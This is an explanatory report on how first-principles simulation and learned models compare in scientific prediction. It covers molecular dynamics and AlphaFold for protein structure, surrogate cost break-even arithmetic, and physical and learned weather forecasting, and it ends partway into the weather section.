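# First-principles simulation and learned approximation in scientific prediction, and what their record implies for paths to advanced AI

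## Simulating from known laws and learning from examples

Scientists use computers to predict physical systems in two broad ways. They can write down the rules that govern a system, describe its present state and calculate forward in small steps. Or they can fit a flexible mathematical function to many examples of how similar systems turned out, then apply it to the next case. For decades, step-by-step calculation was the expected method in weather forecasting, protein science and fluid engineering. Since about 2020, fitted models have overtaken it in some fields and fallen short in others. The contrast also matters for artificial intelligence, because people have proposed two comparable routes to a very capable machine. One is to copy a brain in enough detail that the copy runs like the original, and the other is to train a model on examples without copying any particular brain.

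A *first-principles simulation* predicts by computing a system forward, step by step, from physical or biophysical rules. In molecular dynamics, the standard example in chemistry, a program stores the position and velocity of every atom in, say, a protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the force on each atom, moves all the atoms over a time step of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats from the new positions. A physical weather model does much the same with wind, temperature and moisture on a global grid.

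A *learned approximation* is a model whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, are set by fitting the model to examples. It maps inputs to outcomes without computing every intermediate physical step. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence without simulating the folding. Some learned models do advance through time, but in much longer steps than the physics would allow in a simulation.

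### Most methods are mixtures

Very few methods in use rely only on known laws or only on examples. In molecular dynamics, calculating the forces exactly would require quantum mechanics, which takes far too much computation for a large molecule, so chemists use an approximate formula called a force field. *Towards empirical force fields that match experimental observables* (Fröhlking, Bernetti and colleagues, 2020) describes four widely used force fields that share the same form, with springs for the bonds and the angles between them, a periodic term for twisting around a bond, and terms for the attraction, repulsion and electric charge between atoms. The form comes from physics, but chemists fit the constants in it (such as how stiff each spring is and how much charge each atom carries) to quantum calculations and laboratory measurements, mostly on small molecules. For one force field, they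 fitted the attraction and repulsion constants to the heat needed to vaporise pure liquids such as benzene, and they use the same constants for fragments of sugars and proteins. Fröhlking and colleagues find it "almost a miracle" that such formulas can pick out the folded state of a protein at all.

Climate models also have fitted parts. They contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, and experts routinely adjust these, often by hand, until the model's climate agrees with the observed one (Seneca, Bintanja and Selten, 2025, *Climate Model Tuning with Adaptive Supermodeling*). *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) reports that when modellers tune several such parts together, they often reach the target because errors cancel. A good match to the past is then weaker evidence that each part is correct than it seems.

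Mixtures can also start with a learned model, as with some networks that incur a penalty during training whenever their output violates a known equation. In chemistry, researchers replace the force-field formula in molecular dynamics with a neural network, so that a learned model supplies the forces and ordinary mechanics moves the atoms. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025) describes a physical climate model with one data-driven equation, for cloud cover. Even this single replacement required retuning, because the new equation at first produced far too much cloud. It therefore helps to ask which parts of a method come from rules and which from fitting.

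### How simulations go wrong

A simulation can go wrong because its equations or constants misdescribe the system. It can also have the right equations and constants but the wrong starting state. Even when all of these are right, there may be too little computing power, so the run ends before the event of interest or covers only a few of the system's possible states.

ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, attributes the loss of forecast skill at longer range to uncertain initial conditions and approximations in the model, both of which cause errors that grow with time. It adds that forecasters cannot fully separate the two. Observations don't cover the whole atmosphere, so the starting state comes partly from running the model and contains some of the model's errors. The centre therefore runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts, 50 of them from slightly altered starting conditions,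 with random disturbances to the model's physics as well. The spread of the results gives an estimate of the uncertainty.

The starting structure also matters in molecular simulation, but debates about errors usually focus on whether the force field (the rules for how atoms interact) is inaccurate or the runs are too short. *RNA Dynamics and Interactions Revealed through Atomistic Simulations* (2025) treats the first as a problem of accuracy and the second as a problem of precision. Longer runs improve only precision. Too little computing can hide an inaccurate force field, because its errors show up only when they are larger than the statistical noise. Fröhlking and colleagues describe a popular DNA force field that chemists had used for several years before simulations became long enough for the molecule's backbone to twist into shapes that no experiment had found. Several groups then fixed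 the problem by refitting the two terms responsible.

Learned approximations characteristically fail on *out-of-distribution* cases, which are unlike those in the training data. For example, a model fitted to today's climate may fail when applied to a much warmer one. Physical rules often generalize better, though the constants fitted within them may not.

### What a prediction costs

A simulation's running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a small fluid problem, one second of two-dimensional flow on a grid of 256 by 256 points. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the simulation needed 1,000 steps. It took 0.0435 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 43.5 millionths of a second per step.

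Molecular dynamics requires much more computation. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a microsecond of molecular motion takes a billion steps, and a millisecond takes a trillion. If each step took a thousandth of a second to compute, the microsecond would take about 12 days and the millisecond about 32 years. Extra processors can make each step faster, but the steps must still run in order. In grid-based simulations, finer detail also requires more computation. Halving the spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and many methods must then halve the time step to stay stable, so the total computation increases sixteenfold.

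A learned model moves most of its cost to the beginning. Spreading that one-off cost over many later uses is called amortisation. Let a simulation cost S per query, let training cost T, and let the trained model cost c per query. Then N queries cost NS by simulation and T + Nc by the learned model, and the two bills are equal at

N = T / (S − c).

Beyond that number learning is cheaper. If c is as large as S, it never is.

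The formula leaves out the time needed to produce the training examples. For a *surrogate*, which is a learned approximation trained on a simulation's output, someone has to run the simulation to produce them. If that takes time D, the break-even point becomes (D + T) / (S − c). In an invented example, the simulation takes 100 seconds per query, the trained model takes 1 second, and training takes 19,800 seconds.

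| Illustrative case | Cost before the first query | Saving per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost only | 19,800 s | 99 s | 200 queries |
| Adding 1,000 simulations as training data | 119,800 s | 99 s | about 1,210 |
| Same data and training cost, trained model 100 times faster | 119,800 s | 99.99 s | about 1,200 |
| Same data, 1-second model, against a cruder 10-second simulation that is equally accurate | 119,800 s | 9 s | about 13,300 |

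Counting the computation used to generate the training data raises the break-even point from 200 queries to about 1,210, which is more than the number of training examples. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, show that the break-even point always exceeds the number of training examples when each example takes at least as much computation as the simulation it will replace. The extra speed in the next row barely lowers the break-even point, because the saving per query was already close to its maximum. In practice, a faster network usually also takes less computation to train, which does help. The last row makes the biggest difference. Surrogates are usually less accurate than the simulation that produced their training data, and a simulation can also use less computation by running on a coarse grid, with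 some loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the learned model with the fastest simulation that has the same error, since comparing it with the slowest would overstate its advantage.

The number of simulations a learned surrogate must replace before it saves computation overall varies widely among measured cases. In *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025), a study of contact between rough surfaces, the surrogate made up for the computation used in tuning and training after 14 simulations, or after about 15,893 when generating the training data is also counted. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) puts the break-even point on one benchmark at 781 runs of a high-resolution solver, or roughly 15,322 runs of a low-resolution one.

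Huang and colleagues also re-examined a well-known early result for the Fourier neural operator, a type of network built for equations of this kind. The network took 0.005 seconds per query, 440 times faster than the simulation's 2.2 seconds. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. For the 30,000 queries in the original application, the whole process took about 12 hours with the network and 18 without it, making the network 1.5 times faster overall.

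Zhang and colleagues found that harder problems favour the surrogate. A surrogate could need hundreds of thousands of queries to break even on simple textbook flows, but it typically needed a few thousand on flow past several obstacles. Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they timed the same type of network on fluid seeping through a porous material. With 1,000 training examples, refining the grid raised the break-even point from about 31,000 queries to about 920,000.

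The two findings are compatible. The network's error depended mainly on how much training data it had, and refining the grid barely reduced it, so a coarse simulation that took little compute could still match the network. When the physics is harder, the coarse simulation becomes too inaccurate, and a compute-intensive one is needed. The surrogate's error also rose on the harder problems that Zhang and colleagues tried, so a low break-even point doesn't guarantee that its answers are good enough to use.

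### Where the examples come from

The data term can be close to zero when the examples already exist. AlphaFold's developers could use protein structures that experimenters had determined and deposited in a public archive over decades, so they did not have to simulate them.

Measurements have noise and gaps, and large numbers of new ones take time to collect, but they don't contain a simulator's errors. A surrogate trained on simulation output learns those errors, and this difference matters more than price. If a force field makes a protein too stiff, a network trained on its output will learn a stiff protein, and it will score well on any test that uses the same force field as the reference.

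Researchers train most learned force fields for materials on density functional theory, an approximate quantum calculation. *UniFFBench* (2025) warns that developers' tests are circular, because they compare the force fields with more calculations of the same kind. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such force fields already match their reference calculations, and that the approximations in those calculations are often the main source of disagreement with experiment. More training on the same data cannot remove that disagreement.

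To address this, they trained networks on five versions of the quantum calculation and weighted them to agree with experimental data on simple molecules and solids. They then tested the mixture on the density and structure of liquids, which they had not used to set the weights. Its predictions matched experiment about as well as those of the best available quantum methods.

As a rule, a surrogate inherits its simulator's errors, but Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found an exception. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, they trained networks only on the output of a coarse solver and compared both with a more accurate solver. In some conditions the networks came closer to the accurate answer than the coarse solver did. A coarse solver's errors follow a pattern; for instance, it may smooth out short waves more than long ones. A network has a different structure and different error patterns, and its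 errors can be smaller for some waves or after many steps. Koehler and Thuerey do not present this as a general guarantee. Both solvers also used the same equation, so the networks reduced only numerical errors, and the result gives no reason to expect a network to correct wrong physics.

Many data sets combine measurement and simulation. Learned weather models, for example, train largely on reconstructions of past weather, which scientists produce by running a physical model and repeatedly correcting it with observations.

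### Two meanings of "emulation"

In machine learning, "emulator" often just means a surrogate. *Emulation of physical processes with Emukit* (2021) defines an emulator as a "model of a model", a statistical substitute for a simulator, and Koehler and Thuerey use the word in the same way.

Brain researchers use "simulation" and "emulation" in nearly the opposite way. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap for the field. They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, whether or not it reproduces the internal causes. It is an emulation only if it matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well,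 but the diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

By that standard, most machine-learning "emulators" are simulations. The brain researchers' "simulation" also covers much more than first-principles simulation, including learned models that compute no physics. In this report, "surrogate" means a learned stand-in for a simulator, whatever its makers call it, and "simulation" alone means first-principles simulation. "Emulation" is used only for brains, and predicting a brain's activity accurately is not enough for a network to qualify.

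## Protein structure: molecular dynamics and AlphaFold

A protein begins as a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common kinds. In water the chain usually folds into one compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from the gene, but measuring the shape takes months to years per protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021 experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while databases held billions of sequences. The structure-prediction problem is to predict the positions of the atoms from the sequence, without measuring them.

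Researchers had good reason to expect that physics could solve protein structure prediction. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, a review of the field, traces the physical methods to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis, which holds that a protein's native structure, its normal folded shape, is the one with the lowest free energy. Free energy combines the energy of the forces between atoms with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged, and a molecule left alone spends most of its time where free energy is low. So a chemist with an accurate force field and enough computing power should be able to find the native structure by simulating an unfolded chain until it settles.

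If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three local shapes, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible arrangements. A real chain doesn't try them all, because the forces steer it, and an accurate simulation would steer its chain the same way. But the simulation has to follow the chain for as long as the real one takes to fold, and for most proteins that is a very long time to simulate.

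### Reaching a millisecond

Chemists usually hold the bonds to hydrogen atoms at a fixed length, which removes the fastest vibrations and allows steps of about 2 femtoseconds. One millisecond then takes

10^-3 s ÷ (2 × 10^-15 s) = 5 × 10^11 steps.

To run half a trillion steps in 100 days, a computer must complete about 58,000 every second. That leaves 17 millionths of a second in each step to calculate the forces on every atom of the protein and the water around it.

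Martin Karplus's group published the first molecular dynamics simulation of a protein in 1977. It covered about 9 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of motion in a small protein called BPTI. Three decades later, the longest published simulation of this kind covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer. At that pace, simulating a millisecond would have taken over 25 years.

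Folding@home, which Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University started in 2000, ran protein simulations on volunteers' home computers. Extra machines can't make a single simulation run much longer, but they can run thousands of short ones in parallel. This helps because a small protein stays unfolded for most of its folding time, then folds quickly. If a protein takes 1.5 milliseconds to fold on average, a 40-microsecond run has about a 2.6% chance of including a folding event, so a large batch of runs should include a few. In 2010 the project's scientists reported a few such events for a 39-residue piece of the protein NTL9 (a residue is one amino acid in a chain). The piece takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. Researchers can also combine short runs in a *Markov state model*. They sort the shapes from all the runs into states, count how often the molecule moves between states, and use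 those counts to calculate how it would behave over much longer times.

D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, took the opposite approach and built a computer called Anton with chips specialized for molecular dynamics, so that a single run could simulate a much longer period. In 2010 its scientists published a one-millisecond simulation of the protein BPTI, a hundred times longer than the previous record. They also simulated the folding of a small protein called FiP35, starting from a fully stretched chain. It folded in 10 microseconds on average, close to the 14 microseconds measured in experiments, although the simulated protein melted at a temperature about 40 degrees too high. John Jumper, one of the scientists on this work, later led the development of AlphaFold 2.

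The company's best-known folding result came a year later. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, using a single force field and representing every water molecule. They ran each protein near its melting temperature, where it would repeatedly fold and unfold, for between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond at a time. In total, they simulated about 8 milliseconds and observed more than 400 folding or unfolding events.

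Eleven of the 12 original proteins folded on their own to their experimental structures. The twelfth, the Engrailed homeodomain, was unstable in simulation, so the team replaced it with a related protein of the same overall shape, which did fold. In eight of the final 12, the typical folded structure was within 2 ångströms of the experimental one, averaged over the chain. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The three proteins with the largest errors were all bundles of three helices, which suggested a small remaining fault in the force field. Some of the difference might also be due to the lower temperatures at which the laboratory measurements were made.

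This was a success for first-principles simulation, because the structures came from the force field and the sequence alone. But these proteins were unusually small and fast-folding. Many proteins have several hundred residues, and some take seconds or longer to fold. Simulating one second takes 5 × 10^14 steps, a thousand times as many as Anton's longest runs.

### Force field or sampling

If time were the only obstacle, chemists could avoid much of it by starting from an approximate structure. They often have one, because proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes. A model built from the structure of a related protein is a *homology model*, and improving it is *refinement*. Refinement is also a sharper test of the force field than folding from scratch, because the simulation starts much closer to the correct structure.

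Raval and colleagues (2012), in *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all-atom molecular dynamics simulations*, ran this test on 24 proteins from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). In this blind contest, held every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. Each simulation lasted at least 100 microseconds, more than 100 times as long as earlier refinement runs, and used a force field that had recently folded a varied set of small proteins. In most cases, the simulation moved the model further from the true structure.

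Raval and colleagues also started simulations from the true structure. Those runs begin at the correct answer, so if they also drift away from it, a lack of computing time can't be the reason. They concluded that the force field was the main limit. Keeping the simulation close to its starting model improved the results somewhat, about as much as the best alternative methods did, but partly because it stopped the force field from pulling the protein too far in the wrong direction.

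Six years later, Heo and Feig (2018), in *Experimental accuracy in protein structure refinement via molecular dynamics simulations*, studied eight refinement cases with extensive simulations and Markov state models. In all eight, the state with the lowest free energy was very close to the experimental structure, as Anfinsen's hypothesis requires. The rough energy landscape between the starting model and the native state blocked refinement. Barriers took microseconds or more to cross, side routes led to wrong shapes, and there was little energetic pull toward the native state until the protein had almost reached it.

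In Heo and Feig's slides for the 2018 contest, *Protein Model Refinement via Iterative Molecular Dynamics simulations*, the native state's free energy was 0.65 to 2.60 kilocalories per mole lower than the starting model's. At room temperature, the smaller gap means the protein would occupy the native state only about three times as often as the starting state, and the larger gap about 80 times as often. The estimated average time to get from the starting state to the native state ranged from 0.8 to 638 microseconds. The starting model's distance from the native state did not reliably predict this time. The model that started furthest away, at 5.6 ångströms, needed about 3 microseconds, while the slowest started at 3.5 ångströms. In one protein that Heo and Feig mapped in detail, part of the chain had to unfold and refold before it could reach the right shape.

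The force field and the sampling were both limits, but probably at different times. Seven of Heo and Feig's eight estimated times are below 50 microseconds, and Raval and colleagues ran every simulation in their 2012 study for at least 100. If the two sets of proteins had comparable energy landscapes, the 2012 runs were long enough for most of them, which supports the view that the earlier force field was at fault. Heo and Feig used a newer force field, and with its better energies the main difficulty became crossing energy barriers, at least for the eight proteins they studied.

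Computing time was also much scarcer in practice than these studies suggest. For the 2018 contest, Heo and Feig had enough to simulate about 2 microseconds per protein, which took 94 hours on a graphics card for a protein of 129 residues. At that rate, 100 microseconds would take more than six months. Their method improved 20 of 29 models. One rose from 65.6 to 89.5 on a strict version of the global distance test (GDT), a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much of a predicted chain lies close to its true position. Another fell from 72.9 to 59.8. The failures included a starting model with an incorrect sequence alignment, which put residues in the wrong places, and one that began 7 ångströms from the true structure.

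*Deep learning and protein structure modeling* (Baek and Baker, 2022) describes the same two limits for physical prediction in general. Molecular dynamics simulations usually covered less than a millisecond, so for all but the smallest proteins they explored only the region around the starting structure. Rosetta, a widely used program from David Baker's laboratory, makes random changes to the protein's shape and searches for the lowest energy instead of simulating the motion. It also did poorly on larger proteins, and neither approach could be more accurate than its energy formula.

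### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, finds related sequences in databases, and passes them through a neural network that outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen. Jumper and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to follow.

**Related sequences.** The program searches for the same protein in other species and lines up the sequences in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. This *multiple sequence alignment* contains indirect evidence about shape, because residues that touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain, tend to change together over millions of years. For example, if a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge weakens the contact and often persists only if the other residue changes too. The program can also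 use the structure of a related protein if it is already known.

The network also keeps a second table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of residues. Each entry holds the network's current information about how the two residues are positioned relative to each other. Over 48 blocks of calculation, the two tables repeatedly update each other. When two columns of the alignment vary together, they change the entry for the corresponding pair of residues, and the pair table then affects how the network processes the alignment.

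Geometry also constrains the distances between residues. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The developers therefore arranged some of the updates around triangles of residues, so that the network uses the entries for two sides to update the third. The network still had to learn how to use this information, but it didn't have to discover from examples alone that the three distances are related.

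The **structure module** turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It treats each residue as a small rigid object with a position and an orientation, and starts with all of them at the same point. It then moves and rotates them over several rounds and adds the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids.

During these rounds the chain doesn't have to stay connected. A real or simulated protein may have to partly unfold to move a misplaced section into position, which was one of the barriers in Heo and Feig's cases. AlphaFold can correct all parts of the structure at once and close the links between neighbours later.

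In a process called recycling, the network feeds its output back into its input and repeats the calculation, normally for four passes in total. To track how the prediction changed, the developers trained extra structure modules that output a structure after each of the 48 blocks in each pass, giving 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one bacterial protein, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the parts many times and needed nearly its full depth.

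**Training.** The developers trained the network on experimental structures released before May 2018. For each example, the network predicted a structure, and training adjusted its parameters to reduce the difference from the measured one. The developers also hid random entries of the alignment and trained the network to fill them in, which encouraged it to learn how positions vary together.

They then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no measured structure, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three parts predictions to one part measurements. The new network could learn from the earlier predictions because the developers made its task harder. They removed some of the related sequences and cropped the proteins, so it had to reach the same answers from less information.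 Training on the predictions in this way considerably improved accuracy.

Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialized chips. Once trained, it could predict the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one graphics card, plus the time for the database search.

AlphaFold 2 does use a force field in its last step. The network's output can contain small violations of chemistry, such as overlapping atoms, and a short energy minimization removes them. Jumper and colleagues found that this did not make the structures more accurate. In the 2020 contest, CASP14, Heo, Janson and Feig used a new simulation protocol to refine predicted structures. It improved most other teams' models but often made AlphaFold's worse, as they report in *Physics-based protein structure refinement in the era of artificial intelligence* (2021). They still see potential for refinement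 by simulation, and suggest that it needs to include neighbouring parts of the protein and partner molecules that hold a structure in place.

### The CASP14 result and the data behind it

CASP14 compared 146 entries on 87 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as units. The correct structures were not yet public, so no team could have trained on them. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms.

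A contest with 87 domains might happen to suit one method, so the developers also tested AlphaFold on experimental structures released after its training data cutoff. For 3,144 protein chains without a close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. This test used whole chains, where a small mistake in how two domains fit together can produce a large error.

This work could not have succeeded without other people's measurements. Baek and Baker attribute the success of AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, a similar network from Baker's laboratory, to the many tens of thousands of structures that structural biologists had solved over 50 years. The evolutionary records were just as important. One of the collections AlphaFold searched contains 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from soil and seawater samples.

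Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that going beyond about 100 added little. When they removed two large collections of environmental sequences, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The researchers suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape early on, and can refine the details without it.

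AlphaFold's advantage over competing methods must come largely from the design of its network and its training. The archive of structures and most of the sequence databases were public, yet the best competing method had almost three times the error. When the developers removed components one at a time, they found that many contributed to the gain and that no single idea accounted for it.

Some of those components, such as the triangle updates and the treatment of rotations, contain physical knowledge. Jumper and colleagues say the design combines physical and evolutionary approaches, and that the built-in geometry let the network learn much more from a limited number of structures. But AlphaFold learned to form hydrogen bonds correctly without a formula for the attraction between charges. A classical force field has hundreds of fitted parameters in a form that physicists chose, whereas AlphaFold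 has millions of parameters and its developers left the form of the interactions open.

### Predicting a fold and explaining it

AlphaFold predicts what a protein folds into without explaining how or why it folds, which is a common objection to it. The simulations did give an explanation, at least for small proteins. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues found that the chain usually takes on roughly its final layout early, while most contacts between distant residues form late. The parts that form first tend to be those that already appear briefly in the unfolded chain. For nine of the 11 proteins they could analyse this way, the different folding paths were variations on a single route.

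Many users need only the final structure. In 2021, experimenters were already using AlphaFold's predictions to interpret X-ray and electron-microscope data, which doesn't require knowing the path by which a protein folds. However, the predictions don't explain how folding happens.

AlphaFold may also have learned some of the physics. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested whether it had learned an approximate energy function, which scores how favourable a shape is for a given sequence. They removed the related sequences and gave the network only a protein's own sequence and a candidate structure without its side chains. They did this for many good and bad candidates for the same protein, and ranked them by the network's confidence in its output. The ranking matched the candidates' true quality at least as well as the best existing methods did. They proposed that AlphaFold uses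 related sequences to find the right region among the huge number of possible shapes, then uses its learned energy function to settle the details. If they are right, AlphaFold solves the sampling problem with evolutionary data and uses a learned function in place of the force field.

Baek and Baker report that RoseTTAFold, given only one sequence each time, accurately predicted the structures of proteins that scientists had designed from scratch. These proteins have no evolutionary history, so the network must have learned something general about how sequence relates to structure. But designed proteins are more regular than natural ones, and for natural proteins both RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold generally needed at least 30 related sequences.

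There are also good reasons to doubt that this function is close to physical energy. AlphaFold can correctly predict proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, even though its input doesn't include the haem. A faithful simulation of the chain alone shouldn't produce that structure. As Jumper and colleagues explain, AlphaFold produces the structure most likely to appear in the archive, whatever surroundings the protein was measured in. That is often, but not always, the chain's lowest-energy structure. Roney and Ovchinnikov's result therefore supports the claim that AlphaFold has learned a score that is very good at recognizing native-like shapes, but not that it has learned a general theory of the forces.

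AlphaFold's 192 intermediate structures are stages in a calculation, and there is no reason to expect a real protein chain to go through them as it folds. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared laboratory data on how proteins fold with the paths that AlphaFold 2 and seven other predictors take. The paths contained some information about folding, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. They also didn't match the intermediate structures or folding speeds that experimenters had measured.

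Physical simulations have a weaker version of the same problem. *Benchmarking all-atom simulations using hydrogen exchange* (Skinner, Yu and colleagues) compared simulations of a small protein with an experiment that detects when individual hydrogen bonds break. The force field reproduced the folded structure, but the simulated unfolded chains were too compact and kept too many hydrogen bonds. A simulation can end at the right structure and still misdescribe the states that lead there. The objection to AlphaFold as an explanation is correct, but simulated folding paths also need checking against experiments before anyone treats them as the true mechanism.

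### Single structures in 2026

There is little left to gain on the basic task that AlphaFold 2 was built for. In CASP16, the 2024 round, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls fold prediction for single domains "nearly solved". The remaining errors involved cases such as irregular stretches, shortened sequences, and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. Coverage has also grown. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas of structures predicted by another learned model, ESMFold2.

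Progress on harder tasks has been slower. CASP (2026), the organizers' page for the latest round, reports that the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau" after large gains for single proteins in 2020 and for protein complexes in 2022. It lists complexes of antibodies with their targets as a major failure area for learned methods. Antibodies adapt to a new target within one person's body, so there is no long evolutionary record of the two changing together. Proteins with few known relatives, very large complexes and proteins in cell membranes also remain difficult. For RNA and DNA, where experimenters have measured far fewer structures, learned methods were usually no better than classical ones in 2024, and both did badly without a related structure to copy. Many of these weaknesses are to be expected from a method that depends so much on measured structures and related sequences.

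Another weakness is that AlphaFold 2 was built to predict one shape for each protein, while many proteins switch between several. CASP17, the 2026 round, expanded its tests of predictions for sets of shapes. Researchers have also begun to train networks such as BioEmu on simulations to predict these sets.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on November 30, 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel, then scores the candidate structures and picks the best. The team did better than its competitors, but we can't tell whether the plateau has ended without the accuracy figures.

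General-purpose AI models have also started to predict structures. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, gave 12 coding agents targets from the 2024 contest and barred them from using other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 on GDT when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins that had a close relative of known structure. When a search found no such relative, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3. Ouyang (2026), in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues from a separate test that such models mostly remember structures from their training data. The drop in score without databases suggests that this memory is of limited use on recent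 proteins.

The agents could also check their work with Rosetta and a traditional force field. When an agent had made two attempts at the same protein, the lower-energy attempt was the better one barely more often than chance. This is consistent with Heo and Feig's finding that the native state had the lowest free energy but structures far from it were only weakly driven toward it. A force field may give the correct structure the lowest energy and still be of little help in choosing between two incorrect ones.

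## Weather forecasting: physical models and learned models

Simulation became the practical way to forecast the weather, as it never did for finding a protein's shape. For about 70 years, weather services have computed forecasts from the equations of the atmosphere, and the forecasts have slowly improved. Learned models therefore had to compete with a mature method. Since about 2022 they have outperformed it on many measures, but they still depend on physics-based systems for their training data and usually for the initial conditions of each forecast.

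### How a physical forecast works

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each cell. The equations are those of ordinary physics: forces accelerate air, mass and energy don't appear from nowhere, and a gas law links pressure to temperature and density. In slightly simplified form, the equation for the eastward wind u is

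du/dt = fv − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + F

Here v is the northward wind, f is the strength of the Earth's turning effect at that latitude, ρ is the density of the air, and ∂p/∂x is how fast the pressure rises toward the east. The right-hand side is how fast the wind is changing now. The computer multiplies this rate by a short time step and adds the result to the current wind to get the wind a little later. It does the same for the other quantities, then repeats. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast has cells about 9 kilometres wide and steps of 7.5 minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

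The last term, F, covers friction and the effects of anything too small for the grid. The rising air in a thunderstorm may be only a kilometre or two across, but it changes the wind and temperature of the whole grid cell. Modellers estimate these effects with *parametrisations*, formulas that take the average conditions in a cell and return the combined effect of the small processes inside it. These formulas contain many of the fitted constants in a weather model.

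The forecast also needs a starting state, and instruments measure only part of the atmosphere. *Data assimilation* fills the gaps. Forecasters take a recent short forecast as a first guess and correct it toward new observations, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. Suppose the first guess for a cell is 20 degrees, with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer there reads 23 degrees, with an error variance of 2 (one thermometer is an imperfect guide to the average of a whole cell). The best estimate is

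20 + [1 / (1 + 2)] × (23 − 20) = 21 degrees.

Weather centres do this for many millions of values at once. ECMWF searches for the starting state whose model run best fits all the observations made over several hours. The equations then carry information from places with instruments to places without them.

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, tried to compute a forecast by hand and published the result in 1922. His method gave a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals in six hours, when the real pressure had barely changed. Small imbalances in his starting data caused the error. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first successful computer forecasts, on the ENIAC, using much simpler equations. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

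Forecasts then improved slowly and steadily, by about one day per decade according to a 2015 review by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet. A six-day forecast became roughly as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years before. Faster computers, satellites, and better assimilation and parametrisations all contributed. Since the 1990s, weather centres have also run ensembles, which turn a single forecast into a set of probabilities.

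### Training a network on past weather

A learned forecaster needs many examples of one global state of the atmosphere followed by the next. Raw observations are too patchy for this, so developers use a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather. A weather centre produces it by repeating data assimilation over decades of archived observations with one fixed version of its physical model. Most learned models use ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF. ERA5 has a value for every point on its grid, and where nobody measured anything, that value comes largely from the physical model. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the two datasets it tests against, one of which is ERA5, as "approximations of reality".

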